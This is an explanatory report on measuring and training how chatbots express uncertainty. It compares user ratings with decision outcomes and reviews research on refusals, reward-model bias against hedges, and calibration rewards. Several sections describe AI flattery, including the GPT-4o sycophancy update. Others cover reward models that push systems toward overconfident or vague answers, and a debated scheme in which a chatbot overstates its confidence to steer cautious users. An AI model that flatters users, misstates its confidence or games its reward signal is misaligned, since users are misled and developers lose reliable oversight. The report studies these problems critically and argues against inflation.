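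Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then false answers, then refusals. On a scale from 1 to 5, true and false answers together scored about 1.9 points higher than refusals. Participants rated false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than true ones, so they didn't simply mistake them for true answers. They were also about 0.75 points less satisfied with false answers, so satisfaction depended somewhat on accuracy, but it depended much more on whether they got an answer.

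Giving a reason for refusals helped when they were rare. When two of the 18 responses were refusals, a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. Average satisfaction across all 18 responses was still slightly lower in the group that saw two refusals with reasons than in the group that saw no refusals (3.21 against 3.38).

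At the end, participants rated the whole system on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. These ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups, except among people with a strong need for definite answers, who rated the system that never refused about 0.4 points higher than the others. An evaluator who used ratings of individual responses would conclude that refusals have a serious downside, while one who used only the final ratings might conclude that they have none.

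Nobody in this study had to act on an answer, so it can't show whether the preference for false answers would have harmed anyone. The refusals replaced equal numbers of true and false answers. A shopper who trusts whatever she reads would therefore do two more look-ups and make one fewer error if she got two refusals instead of one true and one false answer. If an error is as bad as ten look-ups, she is better off by the equivalent of eight look-ups, even if she is less satisfied. But if she is suspicious enough to check the false answer and trusts the true one, the refusals give her one extra look-up.

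It matters whether people who rate a false answer as less accurate would also check it. Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI persona made up answers to unanswerable questions and users accepted them more than half the time, which suggests many wouldn't check. To find out, an evaluator could repeat the study and let participants either use each answer or pay a small amount to check it.

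The study also leaves open whether people would value a system that refuses mainly when it is likely to be wrong. Participants judged the refusing systems' answers no more accurate than those of the system that always answered, and they were right, since half the answers were true in every group. If a system withheld mainly the answers that were likely to be wrong, the rest would be more accurate, and users might come to notice.

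### Ratings of a system that disagrees

People may also rate a system lower for disagreeing with them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were told to be agreeable to different degrees, and the fourth had no personality instructions. In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed for wrong answers. By the end, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without personality instructions and 8.7% for the most agreeable one.

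In a separate study, 200 people each talked with one of the versions about policies such as a four-day working week. The objective version received the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the version without instructions. The two agreeable versions didn't score significantly higher than the version without instructions.

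This gap compares accuracy in one task with approval in another. The policy questions had no right answers, so participants who preferred the agreeable versions weren't choosing less accurate ones. The instructions also changed the tone as well as the amount of disagreement. In a third study, 198 other people got feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of their final drafts didn't differ significantly between versions. None of these studies tested stated uncertainty, but they suggest that users could rate a chatbot lower for correcting a shopper who is sure that a TV has 8K, even if the chatbot states its confidence perfectly.

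### Confident advisers and uncertain advice

Psychologists studied what people want from forecasters long before chatbots. In *Good probabilistic forecasters*, Yates and colleagues (1996) started from the "consumer's" view instead of a scoring rule. Price and Stone later described a "confidence heuristic", by which people take an adviser's confidence as a sign of knowledge. If chatbot users do the same, a system can look more competent just by sounding sure.

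People can like a confident adviser without disliking uncertain advice. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) tested the two separately in 11 studies, giving 4,806 participants advice about uncertain events. Participants rated advisers who said they were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones. But they didn't mind advisers who gave a range or a probability, or who said that one outcome was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice.

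In a set of follow-up studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that participants were more likely to choose an adviser's forecast over their own when it came with a confidence interval. This was true in all but one of the studies, although the difference wasn't always significant.

These results suggest that a chatbot should state uncertainty as a fact about the question, as in "there is a 70% chance that this set has 8K", instead of opening with "I'm not sure". Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports one exception in its summary of the 2018 research. Participants gave confident advisers lower ratings for adding "probably", one of the most common hedges a chatbot can use.

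The findings may not transfer fully to chatbots. A probability can make a forecaster look careful because people know the future is uncertain. But the same probability might make a chatbot look uninformed when the question is about a fact someone could look up, such as a television's resolution.

People can also benefit from wording they don't like. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, the hedge "I'm not sure, but" lowered participants' confidence in the AI but improved their accuracy. An evaluator who kept only the wording that people liked might have dropped it.

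Advice can also be persuasive without being useful. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people gave their views on factual claims and matters of opinion before and after reading an AI's response. Detailed responses with a moderately confident tone changed their beliefs most. So a moderate hedge doesn't necessarily make people ignore an answer, but being persuaded helps them only if the answer is right.

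### Why ratings and outcomes can diverge

Timing is one reason preference ratings and decision outcomes can differ. If users give a rating before they know the outcome, as in the experiment by Liang and colleagues, it may have little relation to how well the purchase turns out.

Telling people whether they were right may not be enough to correct this. Sabouri and colleagues told participants after every claim whether their final answer was right, yet participants' ranking of the styles still differed from the ranking by accuracy gain. With five claims per style, a gain of 22 points is about one extra correct answer, and a gain of 10 points is about half of one. Few people could notice such a difference, but anyone can notice long or confusing advice. Outcomes from a large group can therefore reveal an advantage that a single rater could not see.

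A hedge can also feel unhelpful. When the shopper asks whether the television has 8K and the answer is "I'm not sure," she has to find out for herself. She notices the extra work immediately, but not the mistake that the hedge may have prevented. The low ratings for refusals fit this explanation. Nahar and colleagues also found that people tended to be more satisfied with responses that seemed more confident, but this correlation doesn't show that confidence caused the satisfaction.

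A third reason is that errors seldom affect the raters themselves. An annotator who compares two answers about a television isn't going to buy it, so a hedge is just extra text and a wrong "yes" does the annotator no harm. Nahar and colleagues paid every participant the same amount regardless of their ratings, as did Sabouri and colleagues. Developers who train reward models on annotators' choices have the same problem.

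Paying people by results may help, but not completely. Cohen and colleagues paid people for each puzzle they got right, and explanations still raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. People with something at stake may want to judge an answer well but lack the knowledge to do it.

These causes call for different remedies. To tell them apart, the evaluator could ask participants for a second rating after they learn the outcome, and pay a random half of them based on their results. If the second rating agrees better with the outcomes, timing was part of the problem. If paid participants rate hedges more favourably than unpaid ones, so was the lack of stakes. If neither change makes a difference, people may dislike the wording itself.

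### What ratings can measure

Ratings are direct evidence of what a system is like to use. They can show whether an answer was tiring to read, whether its tone was irritating and whether the user felt it addressed the question. In the study by Sabouri and colleagues, participants disliked advice that consisted of questions. Their dislike was a good guide in this case, because one such style took 18 seconds longer per claim than a plain statement of the key fact and did not improve accuracy.

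Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Bother Me Again?* that an AI assistant acting on a user's behalf can complete a task correctly and still be a burden if it asks repeated questions or seeks needless confirmation. They also argue that people want different amounts of explanation and confirmation at work and in private life. Their test used simulated users based on television characters, so it can't show how much real people mind such interruptions. Still, the possible difference between work and private life is a reason to collect ratings in the setting where people will use the system.

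Ratings are less reliable as evidence that people understood an answer, because someone can find an answer clear and still misread it. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues asked participants which side the AI had taken. Some people moved their opinions away from the AI's position, often because they had misread it, and this was more common when the AI sounded unsure. A short comprehension question can show that a hedge has obscured the answer.

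Users' experience affects decision value because people can stop using a system they dislike. Suppose shoppers without a chatbot would look up every specification, at a cost of 100 for 100 questions. The hedging version in the earlier example costs them 80, so it saves 20. If 40% of shoppers find the hedges tiresome and go back to looking everything up, the average saving falls to 12. A simpler version that saves only 15 but keeps all its users would be worth more.

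The flat version costs shoppers 200, which is 100 more than looking everything up. If they like it and keep using it, they lose more. Continued use therefore increases both the value of a system that helps people and the harm from one that misleads them, and an evaluator can't tell from ratings alone which is happening.

Ratings are most useful for choosing between ways of presenting the same information. Suppose a new version hedges on the same 30 answers but replaces "I'm not sure, but" with "the listing doesn't give the resolution, so check the maker's page". If shoppers rate these answers 3.5 instead of 3, the average rating rises from 4.0 to 4.15. If they still check all 30, the total loss remains 80, and the new wording is better. But the evaluator has to confirm that they still check, because a more pleasant hedge may also be easier to ignore.

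A stated intention to keep using a system is weaker evidence than actual use. Once the shop deploys the chatbot, the evaluator can count how many customers use it again and how often they open the links it suggests.

### Reporting both measures

The evaluator should report the average rating and the average loss for each version side by side, with a margin of error for each. Combining them into one score would hide the trade-off, because a high enough rating could make up for serious mistakes. The report should also give the exact rating question, when people answered it, whether they knew the outcome, and whether they had anything to lose. The refusal study shows that "How satisfied are you with this answer?" and "Would you use this system again?" can produce different rankings.

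For each pair of versions, the evaluator can then report whether the two measures agree, disagree or are inconclusive. If the difference in ratings is significant but the difference in losses is not, the result is inconclusive. The study may have been too small to detect a difference in losses, so the result doesn't show that people prefer a version that is no better for them.

When the measures disagree, it helps to break down the ratings by whether the answer was right and whether it included a hedge. In the invented example, this breakdown shows that the hedging version rates lower only because its 30 hedged answers average 3. If they averaged 4, the two versions would tie. The developer could then try clearer hedges. Someone who saw only the overall ratings of 4.3 and 4.0 might remove the hedges instead, which would raise the total loss from 80 to 200.

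The evaluator should also decide in advance what to do if the measures conflict. One reasonable rule is to set a maximum acceptable loss, reject every version that exceeds it, and use ratings and continued use to choose among the rest. For the television shop, the maximum could be 100, the loss if customers looked everything up themselves. The flat version has a loss of 200, so it would be rejected however much customers liked it. Where mistakes do little harm and people can easily correct them, as with suggestions for a film to watch, the evaluator could set a higher limit and choose among more versions by preference.

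## What follows when ratings train the model, and what can replace them

An evaluator can report both ratings and decision losses, but training on ratings adjusts the system only to earn higher ratings. If raters mildly dislike hedges, this training can produce a chatbot that hardly ever hedges.

### From a rater's choice to a habit

Training on ratings usually has two stages. First, raters choose between pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

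chance that a rater prefers answer 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score 2 − score 1))

Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the raters' choices as well as possible. In the second stage, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common.

Suppose raters compare "This set has 8K" with "I'm not sure, but I think this set has 8K", and choose the direct version 55% of the time. They don't know whether the set has 8K, so the figure is the same for true and false claims. To fit these choices, the reward model has to score the direct version about 0.2 higher (ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2). If training only maximised the score, the chatbot would stop hedging, because the direct version always scores slightly higher.

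Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a hedge by e^(−0.2/0.1), or about 0.13. A chatbot that hedged half its answers before training would hedge 12% of them afterward. With a weight of 0.05, it would hedge 2%.

Training on ratings could preserve hedging if raters rewarded it on wrong answers. Suppose a hedge lowered the score of a right answer by 0.2 and raised the score of a wrong one by 0.6. Hedging would then raise the expected score whenever the chance of an error was above 25%, a decision threshold much like the shopper's. But if a hedge lowers the score of right and wrong answers alike, it always lowers the expected score, however doubtful the answer is. An evaluator should therefore check how a reward model scores hedged wrong answers.

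### How reward models score hedges

Raters' dislike of hedges seems small. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined the datasets behind one open reward model and found hedges in 4.47% of the texts raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

The reward model penalized hedging much more heavily. Zhou and colleagues had it score the openings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. The openings contained no answer, so the gap could be smaller for complete sentences.

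Emphatic openings also scored below plain ones, so the reward model didn't simply give stronger claims higher scores. But users treat a plain answer as a confident one. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models also give too much weight to other surface features, such as length and jargon. On average, these features correlated at −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with those of a reward model. One feature was vagueness, meaning many unspecific claims in place of a few specific ones. On pairs that tested it, reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time. "This set has an impressive picture" is less likely to be wrong than "This set has 8K", but unlike a hedge, it doesn't tell the shopper how likely the set is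 to have 8K. A chatbot trained on these models' scores could avoid mistakes by becoming vaguer while still sounding sure.

Reward models show a similar bias when confidence is expressed as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of identical answers and gave one copy a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other a random score from 0 to 3. Reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the answer. Models trained on preferences also stated high confidence more often than their predecessors. Zhou and colleagues found the same shift in wording. Earlier versions of GPT-3 used more hedges than emphatic phrases, and the version trained with human feedback did the opposite.

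Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether reward models score wrong answers higher when they are hedged. They gave five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, questions on maths, general knowledge and reasoning. Each answer came in a direct version and a version that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model should score a direct right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer.

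All five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones overall. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was only 9.4 points for the model that Zhou and colleagues had tested, but that model was already poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The drop for the four newer models ranged from 22.6 to 30.6 points.

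### Correcting the reward model

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. A reward model converts an answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, before it calculates a score. They averaged the activations for hedged answers and for direct ones, and treated the difference as a direction that represents hedging. They then subtracted the part of each answer's activations that lay along this direction:

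corrected activations = activations − α × (activations · direction) × direction

With α = 1, this completely removes the hedging signal along that direction, and the developer doesn't have to retrain the reward model. The table gives averages over the five models and four sets of questions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged wrong answer scores above direct wrong answer | 17% | 60% |
| Fall in accuracy when only the right answer is hedged | 22.6 points | −0.4 points |
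| Direct right answer scores above hedged version, when the model can identify the right answer | 92% | 65% |
| Direct right answer scores above hedged version, when it can't | 81% | 40% |

After the correction, the reward models usually favoured direct answers to questions they could answer and hedged ones to questions they couldn't. Their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

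But hedged wrong answers still scored below direct ones 40% of the time. The correction was also less reliable for explicit labels of low, medium or high confidence. At full strength, it raised the correlation between the label a reward model favoured and the correctness of the answer from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, so a developer would have to tune the strength for each model. Fein and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with the corrected reward models, so their results don't show how much the correction would improve its hedging.

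Leng and colleagues did train chatbots with two corrections of their own. One trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high stated confidence on answers that raters chose and low stated confidence on answers they rejected. On school maths problems, this reduced one model's ECE by 6.44 percentage points compared with standard training, and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. The other removes the stated confidence before scoring an answer and then adjusts the score:

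adjusted score = score + 2 × (score − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to an answer's score if the answer scores 1 above the recent average, and subtracts 0.8 if it scores 1 below.

Both corrections reduced calibration error, but neither checks whether an answer is correct. They link confidence to what raters would probably approve of, so a model can still earn points for high confidence in a popular falsehood. The second also rewards exaggeration, because its adjustment is linear in the model's stated confidence. If an answer is likely to score above average, stating 100% confidence always earns more than stating 80%. A proper scoring rule doesn't reward this exaggeration.

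### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

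Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. In a small user trial, measures such as thumbs-up ratings looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and went ahead. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured the same kind of approval that had helped to cause it. A television shop would make the same mistake if it trained its chatbot on customers' ratings and then used those ratings to check the result.

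OpenAI's account is evidence that user approval can push a widely used system in a harmful direction and hide the harm from its developer. But it concerns flattery and gives no figures for hedging or calibration, so it doesn't show that the update made GPT-4o overconfident. It also can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because the company changed several things at once.

### Rewarding consistency

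One alternative to approval is to reward a system for stating its actual confidence. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to give a confidence score for each sentence. The main reward depends on how closely these scores match the model's internal confidence, again estimated from repeated answers. Additional rewards for correct answers and for calibration keep the model from becoming consistent but inaccurate.

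Their new step is to have the model estimate how often its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. Suppose the two are close in three of an answer's four sentences, which gives a score of 0.75. If the model predicts 0.5, the accuracy of its self-assessment is 1 − (0.5 − 0.75)², or about 0.94. When an answer's score is above average, training multiplies its advantage on that measure by 1 plus this accuracy, here 1.94. Among these answers, those with more accurate self-assessments therefore have more influence on the model.

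The models were trained on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on ten datasets. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that stated and internal confidence always match.

| Model | No extra training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Metacognitive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with prompts designed to improve this kind of consistency. In a second stage, another language model turns the numbers into hedges that suit the audience. This step barely changed the scores, and the developer can adjust the wording without retraining.

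This method mainly optimises consistency, so a chatbot that gives the same wrong answer every time still gets the top score for stating 100%. Liu and colleagues describe a trade-off between matching internal confidence and matching the facts. For Llama, the Brier score of its internal confidence (lower is better) was 0.26 with metacognitive feedback and 0.20 with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the more consistent version's internal confidence matched the facts less well. For Qwen, metacognitive feedback was better on both consistency and Brier score.

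Human judges preferred the new hedges to those from an earlier method at least 95% of the time on naturalness, helpfulness and two other criteria. These are preference ratings, and nobody in the test used the hedges to make a decision.

### Rewarding quality

Where a developer knows the right answers, it can use a proper scoring rule as the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about a question, give an answer, analyse its own uncertainty and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward was:

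reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81.

With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving wrong answers with 0% confidence. The first term prevents this. With both terms, if an answer has a probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating p, and that reward is p². The expected reward is 0.64 for an answer with an 80% chance of being right and 0 for a deliberately wrong one, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

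The logarithmic score doesn't give the same protection, because its penalties have no limit. An answer with an honest 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that a suitable reward exists for any proper score with bounded penalties.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some of those paragraphs. They compared this reward with the usual one, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

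| | Original model | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward with Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, training task | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE, training task | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, six other datasets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE, six other datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Discrimination, six other datasets | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The right-or-wrong reward involves no raters, yet it made calibration worse on the other datasets and left the model unable to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Replacing ratings with correctness is therefore not enough to prevent overconfidence. The reward also has to penalise unjustified confidence, just as an exam has to penalise wrong answers to discourage guessing.

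This method optimises quality and makes honest reporting the best strategy. It is also linked to value, because the reward equals 1 minus the sum of the error rate and the Brier score. Maximising it therefore minimises the average loss of users who take the percentages at face value, with every threshold weighted equally. A developer who knew that most users had thresholds near 0.1 could replace the Brier term with a bounded proper score that gives those thresholds more weight.

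The results are much weaker outside the training task. An ECE of 0.21 is still high, and Damani and colleagues found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. The method also requires questions whose answers a developer can check, and many requests for advice don't have such answers. No users took part, so the study can't show whether people would act well on the numbers.

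### Rewarding what a reader learns

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, come closer to optimising value by scoring the reader's forecasts instead of the text. In their example, a doctor reads an AI-written note, forecasts what condition the patient has, and then chooses a treatment. Ideally, the reward would be based on the result of the treatment. But a developer would then have to work out how the note affected the doctor's decision and how much it contributed to the result, so Band and colleagues base the reward on the forecast.

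The first of the two training stages teaches a model to express how confident it is. The original model writes many paragraphs on the same topic, and another language model summarises them, stating confidence in each claim according to how often it appears. If 90% of the paragraphs name one band and 5% name another, the summary gives the bands roughly those chances of being correct. The original model is then trained on the summaries.

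In the second stage, the model writes a paragraph without seeing the question a simulated reader will have to answer. The reader, which is made of language models, lists the possible answers it finds in the paragraph and gives each a probability. The reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. If the reader gives Condition A 60% and Condition B 30%, the reward is −0.51 if the patient has A and −1.20 if the patient has B. If the paragraph instead led the reader to give A 99% and B 1%, the rewards would be −0.01 and −4.61.

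The logarithmic score discourages deliberately wrong paragraphs because it is computed from the probability of the right answer, whichever answer that is. Such a paragraph would leave the right answer with almost no probability and earn a very low reward.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in this way and compared it with versions trained to be factually accurate. Readers made much better calibrated forecasts with the new model, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. This was true for human and simulated readers on trivia questions, and for simulated readers on science and medical questions. The model also stated its confidence in individual claims reasonably well when it wrote biographies, a task it hadn't been trained on.

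The reward optimises the quality of the reader's forecasts, which is a proxy for decision value. The simulated reader never chooses a treatment or bears the consequences of a mistake. A perfectly calibrated forecast lets a doctor choose well whatever the stakes, but when forecasts are imperfect, the logarithmic score puts heavy weight on extreme decision thresholds that the doctor may not have.

### Whether to overstate confidence for cautious users

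A developer could go further and reward the system for users' results. This would conflict with honesty when users misread the stated confidence or act on it badly, but not when they follow the cost-loss rule, because the true probability then leads them to the best action.

The shopper who has to make a half-hour phone call to check an answer loses 3 by checking and 10 from an uncaught error, so she should check only answers with less than a 70% chance of being right. Suppose she is too cautious and checks everything below 90%. When an answer has an 80% chance of being right, she checks and loses 3 if the chatbot states 80%, but buys without checking and loses only 2 on average if it states 95%. A system trained on her results would therefore learn to state 95%. Her decisions would improve, but the chatbot's stated confidence would no longer match its own estimate.

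The argument for reporting something other than the honest number when it would improve a user's decision is that stated uncertainty exists to help people decide. If a developer knows that the honest number will lead to a needless phone call, insisting on it puts the system's record for honesty above the user's time. Any wording also influences people, so a developer can't avoid affecting their choices.

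This argument is strongest when users misread words. In the table by Duan and colleagues, people read "likely" as about 65% and "very likely" as about 85%. If the chatbot's confidence is 80%, "very likely" gives a more accurate impression, even if both phrases fit their dictionary definitions. Choosing it is good translation and preserves consistency, because the wording conveys roughly the chatbot's confidence. Telling a shopper who understands percentages that an answer is 95% certain when the chatbot's confidence is 80% is different, because it improves her action by giving her a false belief.

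One objection is that the system can't easily tell whether a user is too cautious. Another shopper may also check everything below 90%, but because an error would cost her 30. Since checking costs 3, it is worthwhile for her whenever the chance of error is above 3/30, or 10%, so she is right to check an 80% answer. If the chatbot states 95%, she won't check, and her average cost rises from 3 to 6. The inflated number saves the first shopper 1 and costs the second 3, so it does more harm than good if more than a quarter of these shoppers are like the second. Even when the average improves, the second shopper is worse off and doesn't know it.

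An inflated number can also mislead other people who rely on it, as a fog forecast adjusted for an airport can. For example, a friend of the shopper's might rely on the number when ordering from abroad, with no way to return the set.

Users may also stop trusting inflated confidence once they see the results. If the chatbot states 95% confidence in answers that are right 80% of the time, one in five of those answers will be wrong. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people answered 50 trivia questions with an AI's help and learned after each one whether they had been right to rely on it. One group saw five confidently worded wrong answers among the first 20. In the later rounds, when the AI's wording was perfectly reliable, this group made the right choice 86% of the time, compared with 98% for a group that had seen five hedged right answers instead.

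Early overconfidence therefore did more lasting damage than early underconfidence. Each group had only 25 people, and the researchers removed the worst-performing 20% of participants. They also didn't test a system that inflated its confidence to help cautious users, so the experiment doesn't show whether the immediate gain would outweigh the later loss.

Inflating confidence also makes a system harder to audit. An evaluator who finds that a chatbot states 95% confidence when its internal confidence is 80% would normally report a fault. But if developers are allowed to distort confidence for the user's benefit, a shop that inflated it to sell more televisions could defend the gap as help for cautious customers.

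The developer can often get the same benefit honestly. The chatbot could tell the first shopper that the answer is 80% likely to be right and that, if returning the set would be about three times as much trouble as the phone call, buying without checking is reasonable. She can then correct the assumption if her stakes are higher. A probability combined with advice also worked best in the road-salting experiment. The drawback is that some users will ignore the advice and keep making needless calls. That seems worth accepting, because inflation puts other users at risk and no test has shown that it helps.

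### When the simulated reader is wrong

A reward based on simulated readers can distort what a chatbot states even if nobody intends it. Suppose the simulated reader discounts the chatbot's statements and treats "95%" as 80%. When the chatbot believes 80%, it earns the highest reward by stating 95%, and the simulated reader's forecasts still look perfectly calibrated. But a real shopper who takes the number at face value, and who could pay 1 to check, would buy without checking and lose 2 on average instead of 1.

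The system may also learn wording that leads the simulated reader to the right number but confuses people. Band and colleagues add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, partly to limit this. Their simulated results closely matched those from people on the trivia questions, but the conditions made agreement easier. Many of the confidence statements were percentages, and they told the human readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer. Real users combine an answer with their own knowledge and may skip the hedge.

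Belem and colleagues found that language models don't capture how much people's readings of a phrase vary, so agreement is likely to be harder to achieve with words. Training with a simulated reader that always takes "probably" as 70% won't teach the chatbot to avoid the word, even if half of real users read it as 55% and the other half as 85%. Band and colleagues suggest studying how closely people and models agree on ambiguous phrases, so developers can adapt wording to particular groups of users.

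A developer could train the model with several simulated readers that interpret phrases differently and have different thresholds for acting, but would still need to test each new version on people who make real choices and don't know how the model was trained. If the simulated readers' losses keep falling while real users' losses don't, the model is adapting to errors in the simulation, and the developer should stop training and correct the simulated readers.
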